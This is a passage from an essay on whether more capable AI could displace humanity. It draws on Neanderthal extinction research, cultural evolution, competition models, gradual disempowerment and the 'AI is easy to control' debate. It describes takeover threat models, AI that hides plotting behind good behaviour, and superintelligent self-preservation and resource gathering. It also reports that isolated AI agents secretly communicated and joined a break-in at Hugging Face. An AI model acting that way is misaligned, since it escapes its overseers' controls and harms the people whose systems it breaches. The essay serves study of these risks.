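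Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, asked whether the reported brain differences between Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens* are unusually large. They used the same method to compare living people in the United States and China, and found larger differences between these two populations in nine of 13 brain regions. Researchers generally see no evolutionary significance in such differences between living populations. Schoenemann and colleagues calculated that the Neanderthal differences would predict a gap in cognitive ability of at most 0.14 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen modern human would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54% of the time.

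Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the 2018 reconstruction, still thinks that a full explanation must include a difference in intelligence. He argues in Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* that even a tiny average difference could matter over many generations. This is plausible in principle. If a slight advantage made the modern human population grow 1% more per generation than the Neanderthal population, the ratio between them would shift about sixteenfold in 280 generations, roughly the 7,000 years for which the two overlapped in northwestern Europe. But nobody knows whether a gap of two IQ points would produce an advantage of that size, or any at all.

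Schoenemann and colleagues doubt that greater intelligence would have had time to matter, since the Neanderthals disappeared fairly soon after modern humans arrived. In Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*, they favour explanations based on differences in population size and absorption through interbreeding, possibly as a result of cultural differences.

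Brain anatomy is a poor guide to ability. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, a 2026 paper on a small-brained extinct human species, points out that small-brained lemurs have done as well as larger-brained primates on many cognitive tests. This weakens the argument from the cerebellum, but it also means that species with similar brains do not necessarily have similar minds.

### The TKTL1 dispute

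The gene *TKTL1* seemed to offer more direct evidence. Its protein differs by a single amino acid between Neanderthals and nearly all living people. Pinson, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans*, tested both versions in the developing brains of mice and ferrets. They also disabled the gene in human fetal brain tissue and edited it in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory. The modern version increased the number of cells that produce neurons in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, but the Neanderthal version did not. Wieland Huttner, who supervised the work, said in MPI-CBG's *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neandertals* that it was "tempting to speculate" that this had improved modern humans' cognitive abilities.

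Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023), in *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, objected that some living people carry the supposedly Neanderthal version of the gene. The original team already knew this. Pinson, Maricic and colleagues (2023), in *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, wrote that they had shown an effect on the developing brain and that any effect on the adult brain was "another question". Their laboratory result may well be correct, but a claim about Neanderthal intelligence depends on the effect on the adult brain.

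In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (2025), Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues looked for such an effect in the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health information on about half a million volunteers. They found 62 carriers of the archaic version. Five unrelated carriers had suitable brain scans, and their frontal lobe measurements mostly fell within the middle half of the range for 2,145 non-carriers. They also compared the education of 30 carriers with that of similar people. Men have only one copy of this gene, and four of the nine men whose copy was archaic had a college or university degree.

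These samples are far too small to rule out a modest effect. The carriers' genomes are also otherwise modern, so studying them cannot show what the gene did in a Neanderthal. But a large effect of this one change on intelligence should have been visible even in a few people. Molz and colleagues also examined 37 other points in the genome where all modern humans were thought to differ from Neanderthals. At 17 of them, at least one volunteer had the archaic version, so some of the changes said to have made us human are not shared by all people.

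Other laboratory work does suggest differences. In one experiment, neurons in organoids with a Neanderthal version of the gene *NOVA1* matured sooner than those with the modern version. In *Rethinking Neandertals*, Nowell (2023) reviews this research and finds no consensus on Neanderthal cognition, though more researchers agree that Neanderthals' capacities for language and hearing resembled ours.

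### What Neanderthals made

In *Neandertal Demise*, Villa and Roebroeks (2014) reviewed eleven explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Most held that modern humans were superior in ways that leave archaeological traces, such as hunting, weapons, diet, invention, the use of symbols or contact with distant groups. Villa and Roebroeks compared Neanderthals only with modern humans who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago, mostly in Africa. Earlier researchers had often used later Europeans as the standard, and so credited modern humans with things they invented after the Neanderthals had gone. With the fairer comparison, Villa and Roebroeks found no adequate archaeological support for any of the explanations.

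European Neanderthals, for example, were making glue 200,000 years ago by extracting pitch from birch bark, which required heating the bark to between 340 and 400 °C while keeping out oxygen. Some archaeologists argued that southern Africans who lived much later, about 70,000 years ago, must have been capable of abstract reasoning because they attached stone points to handles with a mixture of plant gum, beeswax and ochre that they had to dry carefully by a fire.

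Archaeologists disagree about how much skill Neanderthals needed to make pitch. One team argued in 2019 that people could have made it easily, or even by accident. Nowell reports that in 2023 the same researchers concluded that Neanderthals had deliberately made it underground, where they could not watch the process, and had probably developed the technique from simpler ones. *Neandertal Cold Adaptation*, published in 2025, still calls the argument for sophisticated knowledge controversial.

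Neanderthals also made string from plant fibre in France more than 40,000 years ago. At Krapina in Croatia, they apparently wore eight eagle talons as a single ornament. In *Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea*, d'Errico, Mauran and colleagues (2025) studied 16 pieces of ochre, an iron-rich mineral used as a pigment. Someone had shaped one piece into a crayon and sharpened it repeatedly. Another piece had engraved and polished surfaces. The researchers think some Crimean Neanderthals made marks with a shared meaning, but that other pieces may have been used for practical work such as treating hides. Claims that Neanderthals painted caves in Spain are less certain because specialists dispute the dates.

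This evidence does not prove that the two populations were equally intelligent. An ability to learn quickly from strangers, for example, might leave nothing for archaeologists to find. Modern humans may also have had better weapons. Villa and Roebroeks found no solid evidence that modern humans left Africa with bows or spear-throwers, but later researchers have argued that they made the earliest mechanically launched projectiles in Europe.

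Early modern humans seem to have died out in the Levant before Neanderthals did, which also counts against the idea that modern humans were always superior. All known human fossils from the region between about 80,000 and 47,000 years ago are Neanderthal.

### Elephants, plants and calculators

Even if modern humans were proven to be more intelligent than Neanderthals, that would be only one case. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. A defender of the second species argument can reply that elephants and moths rarely want the same things, and that intelligence matters once an animal can plan, make tools and organize others. Humans, unlike elephants, can spray a field to kill moths. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces a general rule about intelligence with a claim about a set of abilities that, among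 living species, only humans have in full.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, give an example of less intelligent organisms harming more intelligent ones. During the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Many scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of species disappeared, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

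The role of plants in the Devonian extinction shows that a species does not need intelligence to destroy another. This is not evidence against the second species argument, which claims that a large enough advantage in intelligence is sufficient for control. It is not reassuring about AI either, as Richards and colleagues think that flawed AI systems of limited intelligence are more likely to cause mass deaths than superintelligent ones.

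They also mention, more damagingly, that they know of no species except ours that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction. If so, the evidence for the rule comes entirely from humans, who are intelligent but also have versatile hands, language, long childhoods and an ability to cooperate in very large groups. A single example cannot show which of these traits made the difference.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as more intelligent. A calculator does sums better than any person but has no power over anyone. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, added that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns. He expected AI to develop into many specialized kinds of mind, because engineers always face trade-offs and a machine built to do everything would do each task less well than a specialized one.

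That prediction now looks wrong. Claude, which writes most of Anthropic's new code, is a general model that can also translate, summarize research and discuss philosophy. A general system may still be worse than a calculator at arithmetic, but the argument depends on whether it can outdo people. Ngo's version excludes calculators by considering only the abilities people use to maintain control, none of which a calculator has. The obvious candidates are scientific research, long-term planning, persuasion and organizing large groups, though nobody has shown which are essential.

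Kelly also objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No amount of thought will reveal how cells age, because researchers have to run experiments, and experiments on living cells take time. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could cure every disease in a week. The argument applies much less to mathematics or software, where a computer can often check a result quickly. The need for experiments also limits only how fast intelligence could turn into power, so a system that needed decades of them could still end up far ahead.

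### Culture and cooperation

Some anthropologists trace human power to cumulative culture, the knowledge a community builds up and passes on from one generation to the next. The dinner fork, for example, was developed through a series of worse versions. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that a population whose members have fairly weak individual intelligence can, over many generations, produce things far more sophisticated than any genius could invent.

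Sometimes a tradition works better than the judgement of the people who follow it. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide. People make it edible by soaking and toasting it for a long time, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious harm over the years. An intelligent cook who stopped early because the food tasted fine would slowly poison the family. The safe recipe lasts because people copy it faithfully, whether or not they know why it works.

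*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares a society to a brain, in which innovations don't depend on a specific inventor, just as thoughts don't depend on a specific neuron. According to the paper, three things affect how fast a society innovates: how much people interact, how accurately they copy one another, and how many different ideas and practices they have to combine. Accuracy seems to matter a great deal. In the simulations behind *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already learned socially had to copy with more than about 85% accuracy before social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions. Populations whose members started out learning alone had to copy almost perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may have exaggerated the threshold.

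Cooperation gives people more to copy. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces human culture to the way hunter-gatherers live. They often move between camps and cooperate with people who are not related to them, so they can combine ideas from different camps.

This could explain how modern humans gained an advantage over Neanderthals without having better brains. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, so each group had fewer people to learn from and was more likely to lose a skill when its few experts died. Archaeologists at Barnham in England found signs that early Neanderthals or close relatives struck sparks with flint and iron pyrite, according to Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*. The next oldest evidence of this technique is only about 50,000 years old. The archaeologist Marie Soressi thinks people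 may well have invented fire-making and then lost it because there were so few of them. *Use it or lose it* notes that several groups of modern humans also lost the ability to make fire within the last few hundred years, and there is no reason to think they had become less intelligent.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. If modern humans had wider networks than Neanderthals, one might expect their stone to come from farther away. Villa and Roebroeks found no significant difference in the distances, though archaeologists can rarely tell whether people traded the stone or fetched it themselves.

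Villa and Roebroeks find a closer parallel in the spread of farming. About 7,500 years ago, farmers from the Near East moved into Europe and largely replaced the hunter-gatherers. They did so because of what they had learned to do, and nobody attributes it to greater intelligence. The two ways of life coexisted in northwestern Europe for thousands of years, and some hunter-gatherers took up farming. Hunter-gatherer maternal lineages still make up 16% of those in Central Europe.

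*Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) lists culture as one of several proposed explanations for human evolution, along with the theory that people became intelligent by forming alliances and deceiving one another. Culture requires intelligence, since people have to learn skills, choose whom to imitate and occasionally improve on what they were taught. But once a species is intelligent enough to do that, the size and connectedness of its groups may matter more than slightly more intelligence.

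### Copying and sharing among AI systems

The cultural explanation holds that humans dominate other species because of accumulated knowledge and cooperation. If this is right, a machine with a better individual mind would not automatically dominate humans. A brilliant person who grew up alone, without language or tools, would have very little power.

AI systems, by contrast, begin with much of what people have recorded, including how to prepare manioc, because developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing. They also have an advantage in each of the three things that affect innovation, though some of these advantages are larger than others.

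The clearest difference between AI and people is how accurately abilities can be copied. People have to teach every child from the beginning, and skills get lost or garbled in the process. A company can copy a trained model exactly, and the copy immediately has all of the original's abilities. Even Richards and colleagues, who consider extinction by AI very unlikely, attribute some of AI's rapid progress to copying that is "nearly instantaneous".

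AI systems can also interact on a scale that people cannot. A company can run many copies together, and they can read one another's work far faster than human colleagues could. But what one copy learns during a task helps the others only if it leaves notes they can read or developers train the knowledge into a later version. Developers mostly control both routes, but METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated and taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

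AI systems are weakest in diversity. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them are in some ways more like one person with a lot of time than like a thousand people. If new ideas come mainly from combining different old ones, each added copy will help less. Developers can reduce the problem by combining different models or giving the copies different information and tasks.

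AI systems are now adding to human knowledge as well as drawing on it. One piece of evidence is METR's estimate that AI assistance accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. When AI systems help build better ones, each generation can start from what the last one achieved, as people do through cumulative culture. A human generation takes about 25 years, while companies release new models several times a year.

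This does not yet give AI power over people. Much practical knowledge has never been written down and exists only in people's skills and habits. People can also read the same books as AI systems and use those systems themselves. Modern humans and Neanderthals may have exchanged some ideas, but each population had its own traditions and used them for its own purposes. Humans and AI systems, by contrast, draw on a single body of knowledge. An AI advantage in using it would become power over humans only if the systems acted together for purposes that people did not share. Whether they would do so depends on alignment, and the cultural explanation gives no reason to expect either outcome.

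### Small and large gaps

Hoel wrote that a small difference between *Homo sapiens* and its rivals was enough. He may be right, but the extinction of the Neanderthals can't establish it. Any gap in intelligence was probably so small that population size, climate, disease or luck could easily have outweighed it, and some of the population models produce the extinction without any gap.

A very large gap in ability would leave less room for luck. With a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, the more able side wins a one-to-one comparison 54% of the time, but with three standard deviations it wins 98% of the time. A large gap can also keep the less able side from competing at all. Chimpanzees, for example, cannot make laws or build fences. Bostrom had this situation in mind when he asked why chimpanzees had not switched humanity off.

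Humans and chimpanzees are better evidence for the second species argument than humans and Neanderthals. But they do not isolate the effect of intelligence, because humans have far more cumulative culture as well as greater individual ability. This is less of a problem for forecasts about AI, because an AI system that surpassed people at research and planning, and could also copy itself and share its results, would have both advantages.

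Such a gap may not be possible. Kelly asks why people assume that the limit of intelligence lies far above us, when humans might already be close to it. Humans were evidently not close to the limit at chess and Go, since programs now far outplay the best human players. The limit may be closer in persuasion or political judgement, where the outcome depends on what other people decide, and even a far more intelligent adviser might often guess wrong.

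## How a stronger population can displace a weaker one without hostility

A population can lose its land to another without a fight. If both hunt the same animals, and one can keep raising children after game has become too scarce for the other, the less successful population will have slightly more deaths than births, year after year, until nobody is left. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* gives the principle in its strict form, that "complete competitors" (populations that live on the same limiting resource in the same way) cannot coexist over the long term. An AI with no hostility toward people might still displace them in this way.

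### Competition for the same resources

Ecologists often describe competition with a pair of equations named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁ × *N*₁ × (1 − (*N*₁ + *a*₁₂ × *N*₂) / *K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂ × *N*₂ × (1 − (*N*₂ + *a*₂₁ × *N*₁) / *K*₂)

Here *N*₁ is the size of the weaker population and *N*₂ the size of the stronger one. The left side of each equation is the rate at which that population grows or shrinks over time, *t*. *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the growth rates when there is plenty of room. The carrying capacities *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the largest populations the environment can support, given how each population lives. The overlap coefficient *a*₁₂ measures how much room one member of the stronger population takes from the weaker one, relative to what one more member of the weaker population would take. At 0 the stronger population's member takes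 no room, and at 1 it takes as much as the additional weaker member would. The coefficient *a*₂₁ measures the effect in the opposite direction.

The expression in the outer brackets is the share of room left. When it falls to zero, the population stops growing, and when it becomes negative, the population shrinks.

Suppose that two populations overlap completely, so both coefficients are 1, and that each would grow by 1% a year with unlimited room. The land can support 10,000 of the weaker population or 10,500 of the stronger. They start with 5,000 people each. Once the total passes 10,000, the land is too crowded for the weaker population, which begins to shrink. The stronger population can still feed its children at that density, so it keeps growing and holds the total above 10,000, which prevents the weaker one from recovering. The decline is so gentle that when 1,000 of the weaker population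 remain, they have only about one more death than births every two years.

The carrying capacities determine how long this takes. Once the land is nearly full, the ratio of the stronger population to the weaker grows each year by

*r* × (*K*₂/*K*₁ − 1)

which in this case is 1% of 5%, or 0.05%. For the ratio to go from one to 10,000, it has to grow by a factor whose natural logarithm is about 9.21. Dividing 9.21 by 0.0005 gives 18,420 years, and a slower start while the land is filling up brings the total to about 18,500. If the stronger population's capacity is 50% higher instead of 5%, the same calculation gives a little over 1,900 years.

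A 5% advantage would therefore have been too small to explain how modern humans replaced Neanderthals in northwestern Europe, where the two overlapped for about 7,000 years. Under the same assumptions, modern humans would have needed a carrying capacity about 13% higher to replace Neanderthals in that time, and they would have had to keep that advantage through several thousand years of unstable climate. Nobody has measured either population's carrying capacity, so these figures show only how large an advantage would have been enough. Greater intelligence could have produced such an advantage, but so could warmer clothing or a wider diet.

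The equations do not show that the process was peaceful either. An overlap coefficient includes any harm one population does to another, so a coefficient of 1 could describe hunters who take all the deer or hunters who also kill their rivals.

### When the weaker population survives

Two populations rarely need exactly the same things. If each overlap coefficient is 0.5, a newcomer takes only half as much room from the residents as another resident would. With capacities of 10,000 and 15,000, both populations survive. Their final sizes are

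*N*₁ = (10,000 − 0.5 × 15,000) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3,333

*N*₂ = (15,000 − 0.5 × 10,000) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 13,333

The weaker population loses two-thirds of its members and then stops shrinking, because those who remain compete less with one another and can live on the food the newcomers leave. Displacement can therefore be severe and permanent without ending in extinction.

This protection works well against a slightly stronger rival, but much less well against one that can expand enormously. If the stronger population's capacity rises to 20,000, its members take up as much room as 10,000 residents would, leaving none for the weaker population, which dies out. In general, the weaker population cannot survive once the stronger one's capacity reaches *K*₁/*a*₁₂. At an overlap of 0.1, that is ten times the weaker one's capacity, and at 0.01 it is a hundred times.

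How much Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped is therefore as important as which was more capable. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined data from archaeological sites with simulations of past climate to reconstruct the environments each population used. It found that the two exploited similar niches and attributed the extinction to competition. But two populations can live in the same valleys and hunt different animals, so a shared environment does not prove a coefficient close to 1.

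Modern humans could also have harmed Neanderthals by occupying the best places. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, a 2025 study of the territory that suited Neanderthals, considers direct confrontation between the two populations unsubstantiated. It suggests that the mere presence of *Homo sapiens* may have kept Neanderthals out of the most suitable areas. The land left to them would have supported fewer Neanderthals, even if modern humans took none of the game there. However, Vaesen and colleagues found that the Neanderthals' small numbers alone could have been enough to cause their extinction, so competition may not have been necessary.

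### Culture and carrying capacity

The examples so far treat carrying capacity as fixed and do not explain why one population's should be higher. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) makes carrying capacity depend on culture. It gives each population in the competition equations a "culture level", which could represent the number or sophistication of its tools. A larger population innovates more, which raises its culture level, and a higher culture level lets the same land support more people.

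Growth can therefore lead to more growth. In such a model, a population living alone can settle into either of two stable states, large with an advanced culture or small with a simpler one. Which one it reaches may depend on accidents of history.

A small population can displace a larger one if its culture is more advanced. Suppose that 500 newcomers arrive among 10,000 residents who already fill the land, and that the newcomers' culture would let the same land support 15,000 of them. If the two groups compete for all the same resources and grow at 1% a year, then under the basic competition equations the newcomers would reduce the residents to one in 10,000 in about 2,800 years. This calculation leaves out the newcomers' main difficulty, which is that a small group makes fewer innovations and may not keep its advanced culture. Gilpin and his colleagues included this difficulty in their model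 and still found conditions in which the small population excludes the large one.

Marcus Feldman, the biologist who led the work, concluded that modern humans did not need a genetic mutation that changed their brains to prevail. He also said, in Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016), that there was presumably "a lot of violence going on at that time", and pointed out that a hand axe has destructive as well as constructive uses.

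*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) models two populations with identical abilities. Children learn a useful skill by copying a randomly chosen member of their own population. Adults sometimes forget the skill or invent it themselves. Once enough people in an area have the skill, the area's carrying capacity jumps from a low level to a high one.

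Suppose only one population has made this jump. The skilled population excludes the other if the overlap is greater than the low capacity divided by the high one. If the skill doubles the capacity, any overlap above one half is enough. The less skilled population disappears even though the two are equally good at learning, equally fertile and equally likely to invent things.

Wakano and colleagues also model the populations spreading across land. Modern humans may then arrive in two waves. The first is sparse, has few skilled people and can live among the Neanderthals because competition between them is weak. A later wave with the skill may replace the Neanderthals or reduce their numbers. Unless the overlap is extremely high, the two populations live in the same regions for a long time. This long coexistence fits the slow advance estimated from radiocarbon dates, which Wakano and colleagues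 cite. Modern humans spread from the Levant into Europe at an estimated 0.4 kilometres a year, or ten kilometres in a generation of 25 years.

The weakest part of the explanation is the assumed difference in culture, which Wakano and colleagues acknowledge archaeologists dispute. The 2018 model also leaves out interbreeding and the learning of skills between the two populations. Neanderthals who copied a useful technique from their neighbours could have raised their own carrying capacity and perhaps survived.

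### Rhinos and side effects

Arguments that extend the analogy from prehistory to AI usually cite animals that humans have wiped out. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) uses the West African black rhino. He writes that humans did not hate these rhinos, but were smarter than them and had other uses for their habitats and horns. He thinks that a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, and that humanity could die out as a "banal side effect". He suggests it might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, but considers it much more likely that humans, like the rhinos, would be unable to predict the cause of their extinction.

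The example shows that indifference can be as deadly as hatred, but it combines two different processes. Taking an animal's habitat is competition for land. Taking its horns usually means killing it, which poachers do deliberately, though their motive is money. To displace people as farms displace wildlife, an AI system would only need to want the land or energy they use. To treat people as poachers treat rhinos, it would need to want something from people themselves, and it is not obvious what that would be.

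Intelligence also doesn't fully explain what happened to the rhinos. Humans had always been smarter than rhinos, and the animals survived for most of human history. They disappeared after people acquired better weapons and a large market for horn, while the difference in intelligence stayed much the same.

AI systems do not breed or eat, so the equations apply to them only loosely. *N*₂ could stand for the amount of computing hardware in use, and *K*₂ for the amount that the available land, energy and raw materials could support. The overlap with human needs is fairly small, because people need food above all, whereas computers need electricity, metals and cooling. Some overlap remains because farming, heating and transport also need energy and land. A small overlap would protect people only while *K*₂ was limited, and a superintelligence that could build its own power plants might raise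 *K*₂ greatly.

A more important difference is that people, unlike Neanderthals, can respond through politics, which the equations leave out. People can reserve farmland, ration electricity or refuse to build more computers, and any of these would change the coefficients, such as *a*₁₂, or the capacities. The equations therefore describe what would happen if people did nothing.

### Gradual disempowerment

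*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to think that people might not do enough. It describes how humans could lose control of their future through many small decisions, without an attack or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because they have always needed people to work, buy, vote, pay taxes and fight. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will lose much of their reason to serve them.

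This could happen through the economy. In the United States, payment for labour has made up around 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Most people can buy what they need because someone pays them to work. A company that replaces workers with cheaper and faster AI gains an advantage over competitors that keep their workers or insist on close human supervision. Each company therefore has a good reason to automate, even if all their managers would prefer that people still earned wages. As automation approaches, families and employers also have less reason to invest in training people, which makes AI even more attractive.

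Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich through investments or state payments while their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy by the usual measures. AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, raising the prices of necessities beyond what people could pay.

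Suppose, for example, that a company can earn a dollar from each kilowatt-hour of electricity by running AI systems, while a household can afford only 30 cents. If there is too little electricity for both and it goes to the highest bidder, the company gets it, even though nobody involved wants the household to be cold. This is close to competitive exclusion, with income in place of hunting skill, but it does not require AI to have any goals of its own, since human owners could make every purchase. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this outcome.

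States could change in a similar way. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' cooperation less, and one with automated security forces does not need citizens who are willing to serve. Even cruel governments have always had to keep enough people alive and working to sustain the state. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove that limit, and that humans could therefore go extinct if disempowerment goes far enough.

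The experience of Indigenous peoples in North America has been proposed as a human precedent for relative cultural disempowerment. Many of these peoples now produce more elaborate traditional art and reach wider audiences than before, yet they have little influence within modern states. Their experience illustrates how a culture can flourish while being marginal. However, it is a poor example of displacement without hostility, because they lost their position largely through conquest.

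One objection is that people would notice and resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although new technologies have often provoked movements and conflicts that changed how people used them. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects AI's path to branch or even reverse as people react to it, and thinks anticipation of advanced AI may itself cause major social conflict.

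Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they argue that companies which profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, so the institutions that might stop the process will weaken along with people's economic position. This is plausible but depends on timing. Workers who lose their jobs early can still vote, and governments will still need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. Resistance has the best chance while institutions need people, so the danger is greatest if most people see no reason to resist until that need has largely gone. Jedlička is right that the outcome is not automatic, but conflict over AI would not necessarily end in people's favour.

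### Three routes to extinction

Richards and colleagues reject the comparison with past extinctions. They argue that extinctions generally result from changes in the environment, and that when one species causes another's extinction, it does so by competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming the other species, or altering the climate or other conditions that species needs. They conclude that present AI does none of these things.

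They argue that AI systems cannot physically hunt people, and could kill very large numbers only if someone gave them control of weapons of mass destruction. They add that governments would have to build such weapons first, which would give others a chance to object.

On the environment, they argue that AI's carbon emissions are tiny beside those of construction and transport, and that its energy efficiency will probably keep improving. But the emissions are growing. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, expects CO₂ emissions from data centres to rise by 70% by 2030, mainly because of AI's energy needs (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That would make climate change harder to limit, but it would come nowhere near making the planet uninhabitable. People also decide whether data centres run on gas or solar power.

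Competition for resources is the hardest of the three to dismiss. Richards and colleagues write that AI does not compete with people, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks, and it cannot yet maintain itself without them. Electricity use is a reasonable test of this claim because people and computers both need electricity and their use of it can be measured.

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IEA figures in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is less than 2% of the world's electricity. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 447 terawatt-hours for 2025 and a forecast of 565 for 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA projects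 roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies, which would mean growth of almost 16% a year from 485. Data centres also run websites, banking and much else, so AI accounts for only part of these totals.

Demand for power from data centres is more concentrated than the world figures show. According to the Chinese-language report *IEA: Surge in data-centre investment could overwhelm global power grids* (East Money, 2026), the IEA found that planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would together need more power than those markets now use at their peak. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would require 50 gigawatts, about as much as the United Kingdom's peak demand. If they ran at full power all year, they would use about 438 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Developers may never build some of these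 projects, but in these markets a new data centre can compete directly with homes and factories for a limited supply.

AI already adds to competition for electricity, but that competition is still between people. Companies decide to build data centres, governments grant or refuse permission, and grid operators decide whom to connect. A town that loses power to a data centre loses it to the company that owns the building. Richards and colleagues are right that this is not yet competition between species, and they describe each expansion of AI infrastructure as a checkpoint where people can intervene.

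A checkpoint is useful only if people are willing to stop there, and the incentives Kulveit and colleagues describe make that difficult. A country or company that limits its own data centres may expect a competitor to build them instead. A change in who makes the decisions would be a better sign that people have lost control than growth in electricity use, since people may want what the data centres provide. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies into letting AI systems choose investments and suppliers. If those systems also came to decide where to build data centres and how much power to buy, and people could no longer overrule them, households would be competing for electricity with AI as well as with its owners.

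## What changes when the weaker party builds the stronger one

Neanderthals could not shape what modern humans wanted, whereas AI developers choose what a system learns from, which behaviour to reward, when to release it and whether to build it at all. If they can use those choices to make a more capable AI want what people want, the Neanderthals' fate is weak evidence about ours.

Only a few people make these choices, however. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but those people work for OpenAI. Most others can vote, protest or buy a different product, but they have little influence over how a company trains its next model.

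Competition also limits what developers feel able to choose. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that this does not make a great acceleration the right choice for researchers collectively.

### The case that AI is easy to control

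In late 2023, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Byrnes (2023), a much more pessimistic researcher, reports in the reply *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they called this "a tail risk worth considering".

Belrose and Pope noted that people routinely raise children and train pets, and argued that training a friendly AI should be much easier. A parent can praise or scold a child but cannot directly adjust the connections in the child's brain. AI developers use a procedure called gradient descent, which calculates how changing each of a model's billions of internal numbers would affect its score on a task, then adjusts them all slightly to improve the score. Belrose and Pope called AI a "white box" because training can adjust every part of the system, which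 is a weaker claim than that people can understand the numbers.

They used this to answer the fear that an AI might behave well while secretly planning to kill people. The parts of the model that did the plotting would contribute nothing to its score, so gradient descent would tend to dismantle them and repurpose them for work that did.

Experiments are easier too. A developer can test a model in a huge number of situations, restore it to its exact earlier state, and repeat a test with one detail changed. Nobody can do that with a child, and it would be unethical to try.

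Belrose and Pope also expected AI to learn human values early. They reasoned that a society's basic values cannot be very complicated, because almost everyone understands them and children learn them within a few years. These values also appear throughout human writing, so a model trained on it should understand morality well before it is capable enough to be dangerous. It would then want to help people keep it moral as it improved. Each generation of controllable AI could also help people control the next.

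Critics often respond by pointing to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Some researchers expect a similar break in AI, called the "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly grow and it departs from the values its developers tried to teach it. Pope won a $50,000 first prize for an essay disputing this scenario, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. He argued that human abilities grew so quickly because people began to pass on what they learned, most of which had previously died with them. AI training already preserves what a model learns from one step to the next, so he saw no reason to expect the same sudden jump.

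Some of the optimists' case has held up well. Pachocki writes that rewarding good behaviour during training can be very effective in the average case, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

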